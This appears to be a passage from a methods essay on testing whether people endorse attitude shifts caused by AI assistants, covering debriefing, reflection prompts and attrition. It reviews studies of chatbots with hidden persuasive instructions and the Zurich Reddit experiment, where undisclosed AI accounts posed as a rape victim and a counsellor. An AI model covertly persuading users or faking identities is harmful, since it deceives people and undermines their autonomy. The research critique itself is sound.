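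Bounds require fewer assumptions. Suppose 90 percent of the comparison arm and 80 percent of the exposure arm return, with average ratings of 54 and 60. One common method assumes that the exposure caused some people to drop out but kept nobody who would otherwise have left. A ninth of the comparison arm's returners are then people who would have dropped out had they been exposed. Researchers can't identify them, so they calculate the shift once without the ninth who gave the highest ratings and again without the ninth who gave the lowest instead. If the standard deviation is 25 and the answers are roughly bell-shaped, the comparison average becomes about 49 or 59, so the six-point shift could be anywhere from about 1 to 11 points.

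If 88 percent of the exposure arm had returned instead of 80, the range would be about 4.6 to 7.4. Spending money on reminders and follow-up payments may therefore improve a study more than spending it on recruiting extra people at the start. The range applies only to people who would have returned whichever arm they were assigned to, and it does not include sampling error.

### Randomizing the time of the debriefing

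Participants should learn promptly that researchers have tried to influence them. But once they have been debriefed, a follow-up can't measure how long the shift would have lasted by itself. Postponing the debriefing solves this but may harm participants, who could spend weeks repeating, or even voting on, an opinion they would reject.

Greene and Murphy were unwilling to let people leave with uncorrected falsehoods during a pandemic. In the original study, they showed each participant two of four invented stories, chosen at random, and kept the other two for the follow-up. This let them debrief everyone immediately and still compare reactions to familiar and new stories. Researchers can use this method to measure how well a debriefing works, but not to find out what would have happened without one.

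Researchers can learn both by randomizing when they debrief participants. Half of each arm gets the debriefing on the first day, and the other half gets it three weeks later, after rating the charge again. The table shows invented results. Each number is the difference in support between the exposure and comparison arms.

| When people rate the charge | Debriefing on the first day | Debriefing after three weeks |
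|---|---|---|
| First day, before any debriefing | 6 | 6 |
| First day, after the debriefing | 2 | no rating |
| Three weeks later, before a reminder or debriefing | 3 | 4 |
| Three weeks later, after a reminder or debriefing | 2 | 2 |

Without a debriefing, 4 of the 6 points of shift remain after three weeks. With a debriefing, the shift drops immediately to 2 points but later grows back to 3, as the sleeper effect would predict. A reminder brings it back down to 2, so people still reject the part that had returned. Debriefing the late group also leaves a surviving shift of 2 points. The withdrawn share is lower after three weeks (one-half) than on the first day (two-thirds) only because the late group's shift had already faded from 6 points to 4. Researchers should therefore report the surviving shift in points along with the share.

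Splitting the sample makes the estimates less precise. With 800 people, each of the four groups has 200, and the interval for the one-point difference between 4 and 3 would extend about 7 points either way before adjustment for baseline answers. Early debriefing might also irritate some people enough that they skip the follow-up, so researchers need to check return rates by time of debriefing as well as by arm.

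The late group is still at a disadvantage, but researchers can keep it small. They can state in the consent form that a full explanation will come at the end of the second survey, and send that explanation on a fixed date to everyone who doesn't return. They should not delay the debriefing if the AI has invented facts that people might act on, or if the city votes on the congestion charge within those three weeks.

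## Prompting participants to reflect

Joan learns about the assistant's slant in a debriefing, but she doesn't have to do anything with that information. A reflection prompt gives her a task that makes her think about it before she answers.

The prompt works best after a factual debriefing and a second rating, so that researchers can separate its effect from that of the debriefing. Suppose the gap between the exposure and comparison arms is 6 points at first, 4 after the debriefing and 3 after the prompt. The prompt may have caused the last one-point drop, or some people may have changed their answer simply because researchers asked a third time. A random half of each arm should therefore do an unrelated task of the same length instead of receiving the prompt.

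### Five prompts and their wording

| Prompt | Possible wording | What it adds to a debriefing |
|---|---|---|
| List reasons and sources | "List your main reasons for your view of the charge. Beside each, write where you first came across it." | Joan can connect the slant to particular reasons |
| Consider the opposite | "Imagine a sensible person who disagrees with you about the charge. What are their best reasons?" | She thinks of arguments the assistant left out |
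| Read a balanced brief | "Here are three arguments for the charge and three against. Which is the hardest to answer?" | She learns arguments she could not have thought of |
| Compare answers | "On 3 May you rated the charge at 50, and today at 60. What number best fits your view now?" | She sees that her view has moved |
| Wait a day | "Please think about the charge before we ask you again tomorrow. You can keep your answer or change it." | She has time to talk to people and look things up |

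Joan will make mistakes when she lists her sources. She may put down her nephew's asthma as her own experience, although she thought of it only because the assistant suggested a sentence about clean air. Researchers who saved the suggestions can check her list against them. The wording in the table doesn't mention the assistant, because people who suspect something has biased them sometimes overcorrect.

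Asking participants to consider the opposite will probably pull everyone's ratings towards the middle, because supporters have to argue against the charge and opponents have to argue for it. If every rating moves a fifth of the way to 50, the exposure arm's average falls from 60 to 58 and the comparison arm's from 54 to 53.2. The gap shrinks from 6 points to 4.8, and researchers would report a withdrawn share of 20 percent even though nobody had reconsidered the AI's influence in particular.

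Asking everyone for the best case on both sides, in random order, should reduce this pull. Researchers can also check for it by testing whether the prompt shrinks a difference that the AI didn't cause. If drivers and non-drivers in the comparison arm average 44 and 64 before the prompt and 46 and 62 after it, that gap has also shrunk by a fifth, so the prompt compresses differences of opinion in general.

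A balanced brief, like the materials people read in a deliberative poll, can close the gap by raising the comparison arm's average rather than lowering the exposure arm's. Suppose the exposure arm goes from 60 to 59 after reading the brief, while the comparison arm rises from 54 to 58. The gap shrinks from 6 points to 1, so the withdrawn share is five-sixths, even though hardly anyone has withdrawn anything. The comparison arm also found the arguments for the charge convincing, which is fairly good evidence that the exposure arm's new view was reasonable. Researchers should always report both averages along with the gap.

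Researchers who show Joan her earlier answer should let her choose any number, because the choice-blindness experiments suggest that people readily defend whichever answer they believe they gave. Everyone with a baseline answer should get this prompt, including people whose answers haven't changed.

If participants are told to think about a question for a day before answering it again, a change in their answers could come from reflection or from ordinary forgetting. Researchers can separate the two by asking a random group the same question a day later without telling them to think about it.

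### When reflection corrects a judgment

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) argued in *Considering the opposite* that several biases in social judgment come from failing to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. They tested this in two experiments with 150 participants in total, one on how people evaluate new evidence about a social issue when they already have a view, and the other on how people test an impression of someone's personality. Getting participants to consider the opposite corrected these biases more than telling them to be fair and unbiased. Researchers should therefore give participants a specific task instead of asking them to "think carefully", which people probably believe they already do.

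Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found a similar result for anchoring, in which a number pulls people's later estimates toward it. In their first study, experts who listed arguments against the number were less influenced by it. In the second, the effects of the anchor and of considering the opposite were additive, which suggests that the counterarguments pushed estimates the other way without making people immune to the anchor. A reflection prompt could likewise return Joan to 50 by adding a second influence that happens to cancel the first. Researchers need the prompted comparison arm to estimate the strength of that second influence.

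### When reflection fails or distorts

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested reflection under conditions about as favorable as one could ask for. Their participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. They asked a random half to consider arguments for and against their first reaction, and also "different variants of the scenario or different ways of describing the case". This half had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, could take as long as they liked, and typically took nearly twice as long as the others.

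In one scenario, a disease would kill 800 people. Participants could choose a programme that would save 200 people for certain, or one with a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read the same options described by how many people would die. Among the philosophers, 32 percent took the gamble when the wording was about saving people and 79 percent when it was about people dying. For the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 percent. Reflection did not detectably reduce the difference in either group, and the study was large enough that even a fairly small reduction would probably have shown up.

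The participants also judged pairs of cases in which killing one person would save five, and the order of the cases influenced their answers. Reflection changed these judgments, with 39 percent of those who reflected rating both cases as equally bad or good, compared with 54 percent of those who didn't. But the order mattered about as much in both groups, so a change in answers after reflection doesn't show that the prompt removed the bias.

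Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants didn't know which wording or order they got, or what the other half had read. Joan is in the same position before the debriefing. Once she knows which way the assistant was pushing her, she can look for the arguments it left out, as the experts did when they argued against the anchor. This difference in what participants knew may explain why reflection helped the experts but not Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants, although the tasks also differed in many other ways. That possibility is a good reason to debrief people before asking them to reflect.

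Reflection can also make judgments worse. In Wilson and Schooler (1991), *Thinking too much*, 49 students rated brands of strawberry jam, and those who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert tasters. In a teaching video about the experiment, Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel put the correlation with the experts at nearly 0.6 for students who only rated the jams and below 0.2 for those who listed reasons. In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

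Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that analysing reasons can draw attention to the wrong criteria. Someone might support the congestion charge because the city centre feels pleasanter on car-free Sundays, find this hard to put into words, and write about the cost of parking instead. If she then bases her rating on parking costs, it will be a worse guide to what she thinks. They also found that evaluating many attributes can moderate people's judgments, so they distinguish less between alternatives. This is another way a prompt could shrink the gap between the arms without anyone rejecting the AI's influence. Jam has expert tasters, but there is no comparable authority on whether Joan should support the charge. The experiments show that reflection changes preferences in ways people may not intend, but they don't show that the earlier preference is always more trustworthy.

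### Reflection prompts in experiments with AI

There appears to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which researchers shifted people's attitudes with an AI, asked participants in both arms to reflect, and measured how much of the shift remained. A few recent studies cover parts of this design.

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery and favouring a brand. In one condition, a second program warned people when it detected a tactic and invited them to reflect. People in this condition followed 53.7 percent of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7 percent without the program. In another condition, people also had to write a response to each warning. They followed 63.0 percent, which did not differ significantly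 from either of the other figures. With only about 30 people per condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm from requiring a written response. It also tested reflection during the conversation, and measured people's choices rather than their attitudes.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful prompt wording. Before a group discussion of an American policy, some of the 1,173 participants spent seven minutes writing answers to three questions about their view and the main consideration behind it, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how someone who disagreed might reason. Others discussed similar questions with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral, and a third group watched an irrelevant video. Nobody had tried to persuade any of the participants beforehand.

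| Activity before the discussion | Changed their rating of the policy | Average size of the change (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant video | 17.4% | 0.24 |
| Written reflection | 23.0% | 0.30 |
| Reflection with a chatbot | 30.1% | 0.42 |

The first row shows that about one in six people changed their answer within minutes without reflecting on the policy, which is another reason to prompt both arms. Written reflection made people's positions slightly more extreme than watching the video did (0.14 standard deviations, p = 0.04). This result was exploratory, but it is the opposite of the moderating effect that Wilson and Schooler found, so researchers can't assume they know which way a prompt will distort the gap.

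The written questions are safer than the chatbot for testing endorsement, even though the chatbot got more people to reconsider. The chatbot would expose participants to a second AI in order to test the influence of the first, and people who have just learned that one assistant was slanted may not trust another.

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) used reflection as a comparison condition. In a study of 616 people's views on whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, 164 did a reflection exercise instead of talking with GPT-4o. This helps separate the AI's influence from the effect of thinking about the topic, but it doesn't show whether people who had talked with the AI would keep their new views after reflecting.

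### Writing down a position first

Bhat and colleagues found that people who write with an AI often turn to its suggestions before they finish working out their own ideas. An obvious remedy is to have them write down their position first. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Borrowed or kept?* with 900 Chinese-speaking students and workers, and kept 659 of them in the main analysis. Participants wrote about whether cities should ban private cars from their centres, or whether the working week should be four days.

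People in one group could not use the AI until they had submitted a position and an outline of three to five points. They then had to compare their points with the AI's, record at least one disagreement, and rewrite the text in their own words. A second group could use the AI immediately and was told to adopt its text with minimal changes. A third wrote without AI. The software recorded that the first group adopted 32 percent of the AI's text without rewriting it, compared with 73 percent in the second group.

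Everyone then wrote a second essay on the other topic without AI. Raters who didn't know which group each writer was in scored the essay's reasoning from 1 to 7. The group that had adopted the AI's text scored 0.38 points lower than the group that had never used AI (95 percent interval 0.18 to 0.59). The write-first group scored 0.21 points higher than the no-AI group, but not significantly so after correction for testing several outcomes. Liu and colleagues point out that the write-first group also did more comparing and rewriting, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing first.

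The experiment measured reasoning, idea diversity and originality, but not attitude change, and the AI had no instruction to favour a side. So although one topic was very close to the congestion charge, the results don't show whether writing first protects people from a slanted assistant. The experiment would have tested this if participants had rated the policy before and after the first essay and the AI had been told to favour a side.

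In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tried a milder version with 398 people. Their chatbot helped people think from the beginning, but for one group it generated text only after they had written a position and a supporting argument. For another group, it began generating text after a matched delay, whatever they had written. People who had to write before the chatbot would generate text submitted more prompts than those who only waited, and later spent less time checking AI-written passages for errors. These results are about effort and checking, not opinions. The researchers recruited the delay group later, so the comparison between writing and waiting is not strictly randomized.

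In an endorsement study, it would be useful to randomly assign some participants in both arms to write down their views first. Joan could then reread what she wrote before giving her final rating. Writing first might also make the shift smaller, either because people who have worked out a view are harder to influence or because they feel committed to what they wrote. If the shift were 3 points among people who wrote first and 6 among the rest, half of the 6-point shift would have depended on people using the assistant before they had worked out what they thought, but that wouldn't show that they reject the shift.

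### Whether people invent their reasons

The main objection to reflection prompts is that Joan may make up reasons for whatever view she now holds. She reads that the assistant was slanted, thinks for five minutes, writes a sensible paragraph about clean air and clicks 60. The researchers record an endorsed shift, but she might have written an equally sensible paragraph against the charge if the assistant had been slanted the other way.

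Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment provides some evidence that people do this even with moral principles. Some participants read about pushing a man into the path of a runaway boxcar to save five people, and others read about dropping him there through a trapdoor. The researchers then asked both groups whether it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. Both cases use the man's death as a means, so the answer shouldn't depend on which case people read. But 60 percent of the non-philosophers who read about the push said it is worse, compared with 50 percent of those who read about the trapdoor. They may have adopted the principle because it seemed to explain their stronger reaction to the push. The difference among philosophers was smaller and not significant.

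Joan's paragraph about clean air may be true and important even if she thought of it after forming her view. But she might have found reasons for any view, and researchers can test this by adding an arm whose assistant argues against the charge. Suppose the two slanted arms average 60 and 48 at first, and still average 59 and 49 after everyone has had the same debriefing and read the same balanced brief. The two groups started out alike, yet each still defends the view that its assistant suggested. Their reasons may be sincere, but random assignment determined which reasons they gave. If the averages instead moved to 55 and 53, reflection would have removed much more of the assistants' influence.

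Giving the prompt to both arms is necessary, but it does not answer the objection. If people in the exposure arm invent reasons for a rating of 60 and people in the comparison arm invent reasons for a rating of 54, the six-point gap remains and looks like endorsement.

A better reply is to have people reflect on their views using values they recorded before the exposure. Participants could divide 100 points among clean air, low costs and the freedom to drive. After the debriefing, researchers would show each person her own division and ask what view of the charge it supports. Joan would then have to defend her rating with priorities the assistant could not have influenced. Researchers can also compare shifts among people with different priorities. If support rose by 10 points among people who had put clean air first and by 2 among those who had put driving first, people seem to have applied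 their own priorities to what they read. A rise of 6 points in both groups would be less reassuring. This evidence isn't decisive, because a keen driver may sincerely want emptier roads, and an inventive person can justify the charge by almost any priority.

Researchers can also show participants' written reasons to people who have never used the assistant, and see whether these readers change their own ratings. If a reason such as "it just seems right" persuades nobody, the writer probably had little to support her view. But persuasive reasons may be the assistant's own best sentences, which its operator chose because they persuade. Researchers should therefore also show readers the best case for the opposing view, and check how much of each text came from the assistant.

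Finally, researchers can use more than one kind of prompt. Listing reasons probably favours the view a person already holds, while considering the opposite works against it. If 3 points of the shift remain after the first prompt and 2.5 after the second, the result doesn't depend much on the method. If 5 points remain after one and 1 after the other, researchers should report the range instead of picking one number. Telling these cases apart takes a large sample. With 200 people in each arm for each prompt, the 95 percent interval for the difference between two prompts would extend about 7 points either way, or about 4 after adjusting for baseline answers, if those correlate at 0.8 with later ones. Most budgets are therefore better spent on two prompts that are likely to err in opposite directions than on all five.

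## Testing covert influence in ordinary use, with consent

In most persuasion experiments, researchers have people talk with a persuasive AI about a set topic. Outside a study, someone might use a slanted assistant every day for a year and never raise that topic. The AI can change their view only if they see its message and accept it, and the experiments guarantee that they see it. If a conversation about a congestion charge shifts attitudes by six points but only one user in ten ever has that conversation, the average shift among all users is 0.6 points.

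Experiments could also underestimate chatbots' everyday influence, because participants usually talk once to an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas a commercial chatbot could return to a subject for months with users who have come to trust it. Velez and colleagues ran an eight-week field experiment to test how well covert persuasion works when people mostly choose the topics.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

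The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice input and a phone app, and invited nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to join. About 4,400 enrolled and spent four weeks getting used to the service by doing paid tasks, such as planning trips and checking political claims.

Velez and colleagues then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three arms. For 1,422 people, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone. The chatbot was to do this only when a conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. The other 1,738 used the same chatbot without the instruction. The researchers assigned 632 of these to a single conversation, during the final survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against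 their view. Everyone else who took that survey chatted about autumn. During the eight weeks, people in all three arms earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits into conversations about jobs, taxes and money. Even so, the chatbot seldom had a chance to raise it, and after five weeks only a third of the covert arm had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested financial topics on the home page for participants in every arm. By the end, 60 percent of the covert arm had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income. The chatbot had raised it in about 3.4 percent of their conversations.

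In each arm, 81 percent of participants answered the final survey. The table gives 95 percent intervals in brackets, and positive numbers mean movement towards the chatbot's side.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

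The covert shift was statistically significant on the preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.025), but its confidence interval just reaches zero. The true shift could be anywhere from zero to twice the estimate, and even twice the estimate would be far below the effect of the overt conversation. The researchers also found no effect in any of the seven interim weekly surveys.

The tenfold gap probably exaggerates the difference between the two methods, because the researchers measured the overt effect within minutes and the covert one up to eight weeks after people encountered the argument. The covert shift was 0.099 standard deviations among the 24 percent of respondents who had an opening for the subject in the day before the survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the previous week. The paper doesn't treat these estimates as causal, because people's behaviour during the experiment determined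 which group they were in. But they are what one would expect if part of the covert effect had faded by the survey.

### Being assigned the message and meeting it

The 0.034 figure is an intention-to-treat estimate. It compares everyone assigned to the covert chatbot with everyone assigned to the ordinary one, whether or not they encountered the argument. It therefore measures how much a hidden instruction changes opinions across all users, which a regulator might want to know.

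A reader might prefer to know how much the argument moved the people who met it. Comparing them directly with everyone else would be misleading, because people who talk to a chatbot about money and jobs may differ in their politics from people who ask it for recipes. The complier average causal effect avoids this comparison. Compliers are the people who meet the argument if assigned to the covert chatbot and don't meet it otherwise. The calculation divides the effect of assignment on attitudes by its effect on exposure:

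complier effect = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

The 0.51 means that assignment raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing the intended side by 51 percentage points. If the other 49 in every hundred didn't move, the 51 must have moved about twice the overall average. Using unrounded figures, Velez and colleagues calculate the effect on those 51 as 0.068, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14.

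The estimate needs two assumptions besides random assignment. Monotonicity means that the instruction didn't cause anyone to miss an argument they would otherwise have heard, which is easy to believe here. The exclusion restriction means that the instruction affected attitudes only through the conversations the researchers counted. This is less certain, since the chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without clearly arguing its side. If those mentions also moved people, the estimate for compliers includes that effect and overstates the effect of the argument.

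Even 0.068 is less than a fifth of the overt effect, so the rarity of the message can't explain the whole gap. The researchers replayed people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but their covert shift was no larger. The covert messages may have contained too little about basic income to have much effect. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical overt one.

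### A slanted chatbot on an assigned topic

Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a smaller one on the same service. They randomly assigned all 4,423 enrolled participants to a chatbot that argued that social media is good for mental health or to one that gave both sides. Both chatbots were told not to reveal their instructions. The researchers then paid people to discuss social media with their assigned chatbot, so it had much less need to find a chance to raise the topic.

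This time the slant shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.095 to 0.240). Three weeks later the shift was 0.101, and in the following weeks it was between 0.06 and 0.08. In the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, it was 0.03 and no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers did not preregister this experiment, and in each survey between a third and a half of participants didn't answer.

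Most of the early shift came from two of the five survey statements, one about harm to young people and one about whether scientists agree that social media is harmful. Agreement with the statement about scientists was still about 0.1 standard deviations lower eight weeks after the first survey, when the effect on most of the other statements was close to zero. Whether scientists agree is a factual question, so researchers could have told participants what surveys of scientists show and asked them again.

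### What participants noticed

In the main experiment, people in the covert arm were slightly more likely than the control arm to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (0.12). After the overt conversation, these differences were 1.55 and 1.28. The covert arm trusted the service as much as the others and sent about as many messages, but they were a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 standard deviations each).

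Velez and colleagues conclude that a company trying this would lose users. The evidence for that is thin, because what people say about future use doesn't reliably predict what they do, and actual use didn't fall. The ratings also can't show how many people noticed. A difference of 0.13 standard deviations could mean that nearly everyone felt slightly uneasy, or that a few people noticed what the chatbot was doing and the rest noticed nothing.

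### How far the result extends

The paper presents its results as reassuring, with reservations. Chatbots persuade well once a persuasive conversation has started, but such conversations are rare in ordinary use, so experiments that guarantee them probably overstate the danger. Other figures in the paper support the claim that they are rare. On the researchers' service, abortion came up in 0.04 percent of conversations and immigration in 0.3 percent. An analysis by the AI company Anthropic found that in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterms, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with its Claude models concerned elections or voting.

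Some aspects of the experiment made covert persuasion easier than it would normally be. The researchers chose a subject on which people's views are easy to change, paid participants to keep talking, and added features to steer them towards economics. Other aspects made it harder. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and the researchers didn't train the model to be more persuasive, which a company could do. Participants had known the chatbot for only about four weeks. They also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. Orchinik and Rand found that such warnings can cut attitude change by nearly half.

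The experiment also tested only one topic, which is a narrow basis for a conclusion about covert influence in general. A company that wanted to make users fonder of its products, or more willing to take a chatbot's advice, would have an opportunity in almost every conversation. The experiment is good evidence that slipping a policy argument into unrelated conversations is inefficient, but weaker evidence about influence on matters that people bring to chatbots daily.

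The paper reports no debriefing and no question about whether participants would stand by their new views. The researchers also cancelled a second survey, planned for four weeks after the first, because the covert effect was so small. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the 21-point swing after the overt conversation lasted, or whether those participants would have wanted to keep their new views.

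A debriefing of the covert arm would have been hard to interpret anyway. The margin of error is about as large as the shift itself, and reducing it to a quarter of the shift would take 16 times as many respondents, or more than 40,000. The 40 percent who never encountered the subject would also learn of an instruction that had no chance to influence them, and some might turn against the chatbot's side out of annoyance. Researchers would then record them as rejecting a shift they had never undergone. The social media experiment is a better model for testing endorsement. It used a familiar assistant with a hidden slant, but assigning the topic produced a shift large enough to be worth separating into the part people kept and the part they withdrew.

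### Finding out where influence happens

Before running another long trial, researchers need to know which conversations are worth testing and how an ordinary chatbot behaves in them. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) audited five models that had not been told to persuade. The study took questions from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and had a language model play the user in 15 styles, such as argumentative or upset. Another model then labelled the persuasive techniques in the replies. It found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 AI replies (99.96 percent), compared with 63.4 percent of 372 popular human replies to the same questions.

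The contrast is less alarming than it sounds, because the most common technique was "logical appeal", which appeared in 68.9 percent of the AI turns. By this standard, a chatbot that gives a reason for its advice is persuading. The users were also simulated, so the audit measured what models write and can't show that anyone's attitude changed. It is still useful for choosing a comparison arm, because an unmodified assistant already argues and frames, and a trial like that of Velez and colleagues measures only what the hidden instruction adds. Audits can also help detect covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues point out that an outsider could send a chatbot the same questions every week and notice if its answers became more political.

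Repeated use can change people even when the chatbot has no slant. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had no information about the user, one had a memory of the previous days, and one had a summary of a long questionnaire the user had filled in. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, found it more competent and became more inclined to take its advice. Personalisation made little difference to these changes, and at first people were less inclined to follow the personalised versions' advice.

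Akbulut and colleagues plausibly attribute these trends to repeated exposure, but every group used a chatbot. Without a group that answered the same daily questions and talked to no AI, the study can't separate the effect of exposure from the effect of answering the questions five times. The same problem affects the finding that people who used the version without personal information, or the one with a memory, became less comfortable asking other people for advice. Researchers would need that comparison group to establish that the chatbot caused this change before they could test whether people would endorse it.

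Conversation records can show where people come to regret an AI's influence. *Who's in Charge?* used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 by their potential to distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. That potential was at least moderate in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development. The user seemed to have actually adopted a distorted belief in only 0.048 percent of conversations, and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me".

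That is about as close to an unendorsed outcome as observational data can come. But the study could count only people who returned to complain, and it had no comparison group. It found no actual cases of distorted value judgments, which is not very reassuring because people whose values have changed may see nothing to complain about. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with greater potential for distortion. A trial that recruited people who already ask chatbots about their relationships would offer more opportunities to test covert influence than one about basic income, but the possible harm would also be greater.

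### When the experiment causes the harm

To find out whether people would reject an AI's influence, researchers have to influence them, and if some participants would reject it, the researchers have given them an attitude they didn't want. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, compare this kind of research to medical trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers. They describe an experiment in which just answering survey questions about conspiracy theories raised belief in them by 3 percent some weeks later, mainly when the questions asked people to agree or disagree with a theory. Offering a choice between the theory and another explanation mostly removed the effect.

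Medical researchers use the lowest dose of the pathogen that will answer the question, and Sen and colleagues recommend the same for misinformation and other harmful content. In a persuasion experiment, however, a lower dose can increase the total attitude change. Suppose 400 people in an exposure arm move by six points each. If the researchers weaken the AI until it moves people by three points, they need four times as many participants, or 1,600, to estimate the shift with the same relative precision, and the total attitude change doubles. A weaker dose affects each participant less but is not obviously better overall, so it makes more sense to choose a subject on which a temporary shift does little damage and to avoid anything people are about to vote on.

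Participants can also pass the influence on. If Joan tells her brother-in-law what the assistant suggested, no debriefing will reach him.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, reports that accounts run by language models replied to 1,061 posts without disclosing that they were AI. The researchers randomly assigned each post to receive a generic reply, one in the style of comments that had earned deltas, or one tailored to the poster. For the tailored replies, another model inferred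 the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

Some accounts claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Jaidka and Ahmed later used a language model to help analyse 1,532 of the comments (*How Far Did They Go?*, 2026). The AI claimed an identity in 43 percent of them and appealed to personal experience, which it could not have had, in 65 percent.

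The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better. According to Swissinfo, it also advised them to inform participants "as much as possible" and follow the platform's rules. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that this advice was not legally binding, and the researchers did not follow it. In their instructions, they even told the models that the users had given informed consent, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash*.

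The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was too important to leave to artificial experiments with paid participants. The last point has some merit, as the gap between the covert and overt results of Velez and colleagues shows. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal. Many researchers disagreed, as did the forum's moderators, who said they gladly help researchers who approach them beforehand. The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons, in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), that people who take part in a study are providing a service, so they have to know about its risks, even when those are low.

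The results would have been weak evidence of attitude change. Posters gave deltas to 18 percent of the tailored replies, 17 percent of the generic ones and 9 percent of those in the forum's style, compared with 3 percent of ordinary human replies. But the human figure includes even the hastiest replies, while the software picked each AI reply from 16 drafts. The researchers didn't randomly leave some posts without an AI reply, so they couldn't estimate how many posters would have changed their minds anyway. They also dropped more than half of the posts because of later deletions. The comparison between the three kinds of AI reply is sounder, and it suggests that profiling people without their permission gained almost nothing.

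A delta also could not show that people endorsed the change in their views. Someone who gave one to a supposed trauma counsellor had an obvious reason to reconsider on learning that the counsellor was a language model, but nobody asked whether they did. The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum in late April. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish. The ethics committee said it would be stricter and would coordinate with online communities before such experiments.

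### Consent to possible influence, and repair afterwards

Velez and colleagues showed that researchers can study covert persuasion over weeks of fairly ordinary chatbot use with participants' consent. Their consent form disclosed that participants might be exposed to persuasive information, but the chatbot did not reveal its topic or which side it was arguing for. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that the consent form for its experiments on promoting conspiracy theories warned that information in the study might not be accurate. People can refuse either kind of study without knowing which view the researchers intend to change.

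Consent of this kind doesn't settle whether she would endorse the result, and it doesn't cover every experiment. To test bots that pose as people, researchers need participants who accept that some of the others may be bots. They could invite volunteers to a separate forum on those terms, or ask an existing community's moderators for approval, as Sen and colleagues suggest, although moderators can't consent on each member's behalf. Volunteers will be more suspicious than ordinary users, and their attitudes will probably shift less. This makes the experiment less realistic, but researchers can estimate how much the suspicion matters by giving a random half of the volunteers a more specific warning than the rest.

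Some deception remains even with consent, because participants don't know what the AI is trying to do. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of chatbots with hidden incentives, treated this as authorised deception. An ethics board approved the concealment, and participants consented to the procedures. At the end, the researchers revealed the hidden incentive and the purpose of the study, and invited questions. Researchers can also limit harm. In the social media experiment, the chatbot had to stop advocating if a user showed signs of distress. Akbulut and colleagues noticed in a pilot that their chatbot was making conversations more emotional, and changed its instructions before the main study.

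Researchers who may have left people with a view they don't want have a duty to repair it. A debriefing can reverse much of the shift and test whether people endorse it, but it doesn't always remove the whole shift. Researchers need a separate justification for delaying the debriefing to run a follow-up. After a trial lasting weeks, a general explanation is probably not enough, because few people will remember a passing remark about, say, basic income. After the last measurement, researchers can use their records to show each person the passages in which the chatbot argued its side, and correct any errors.

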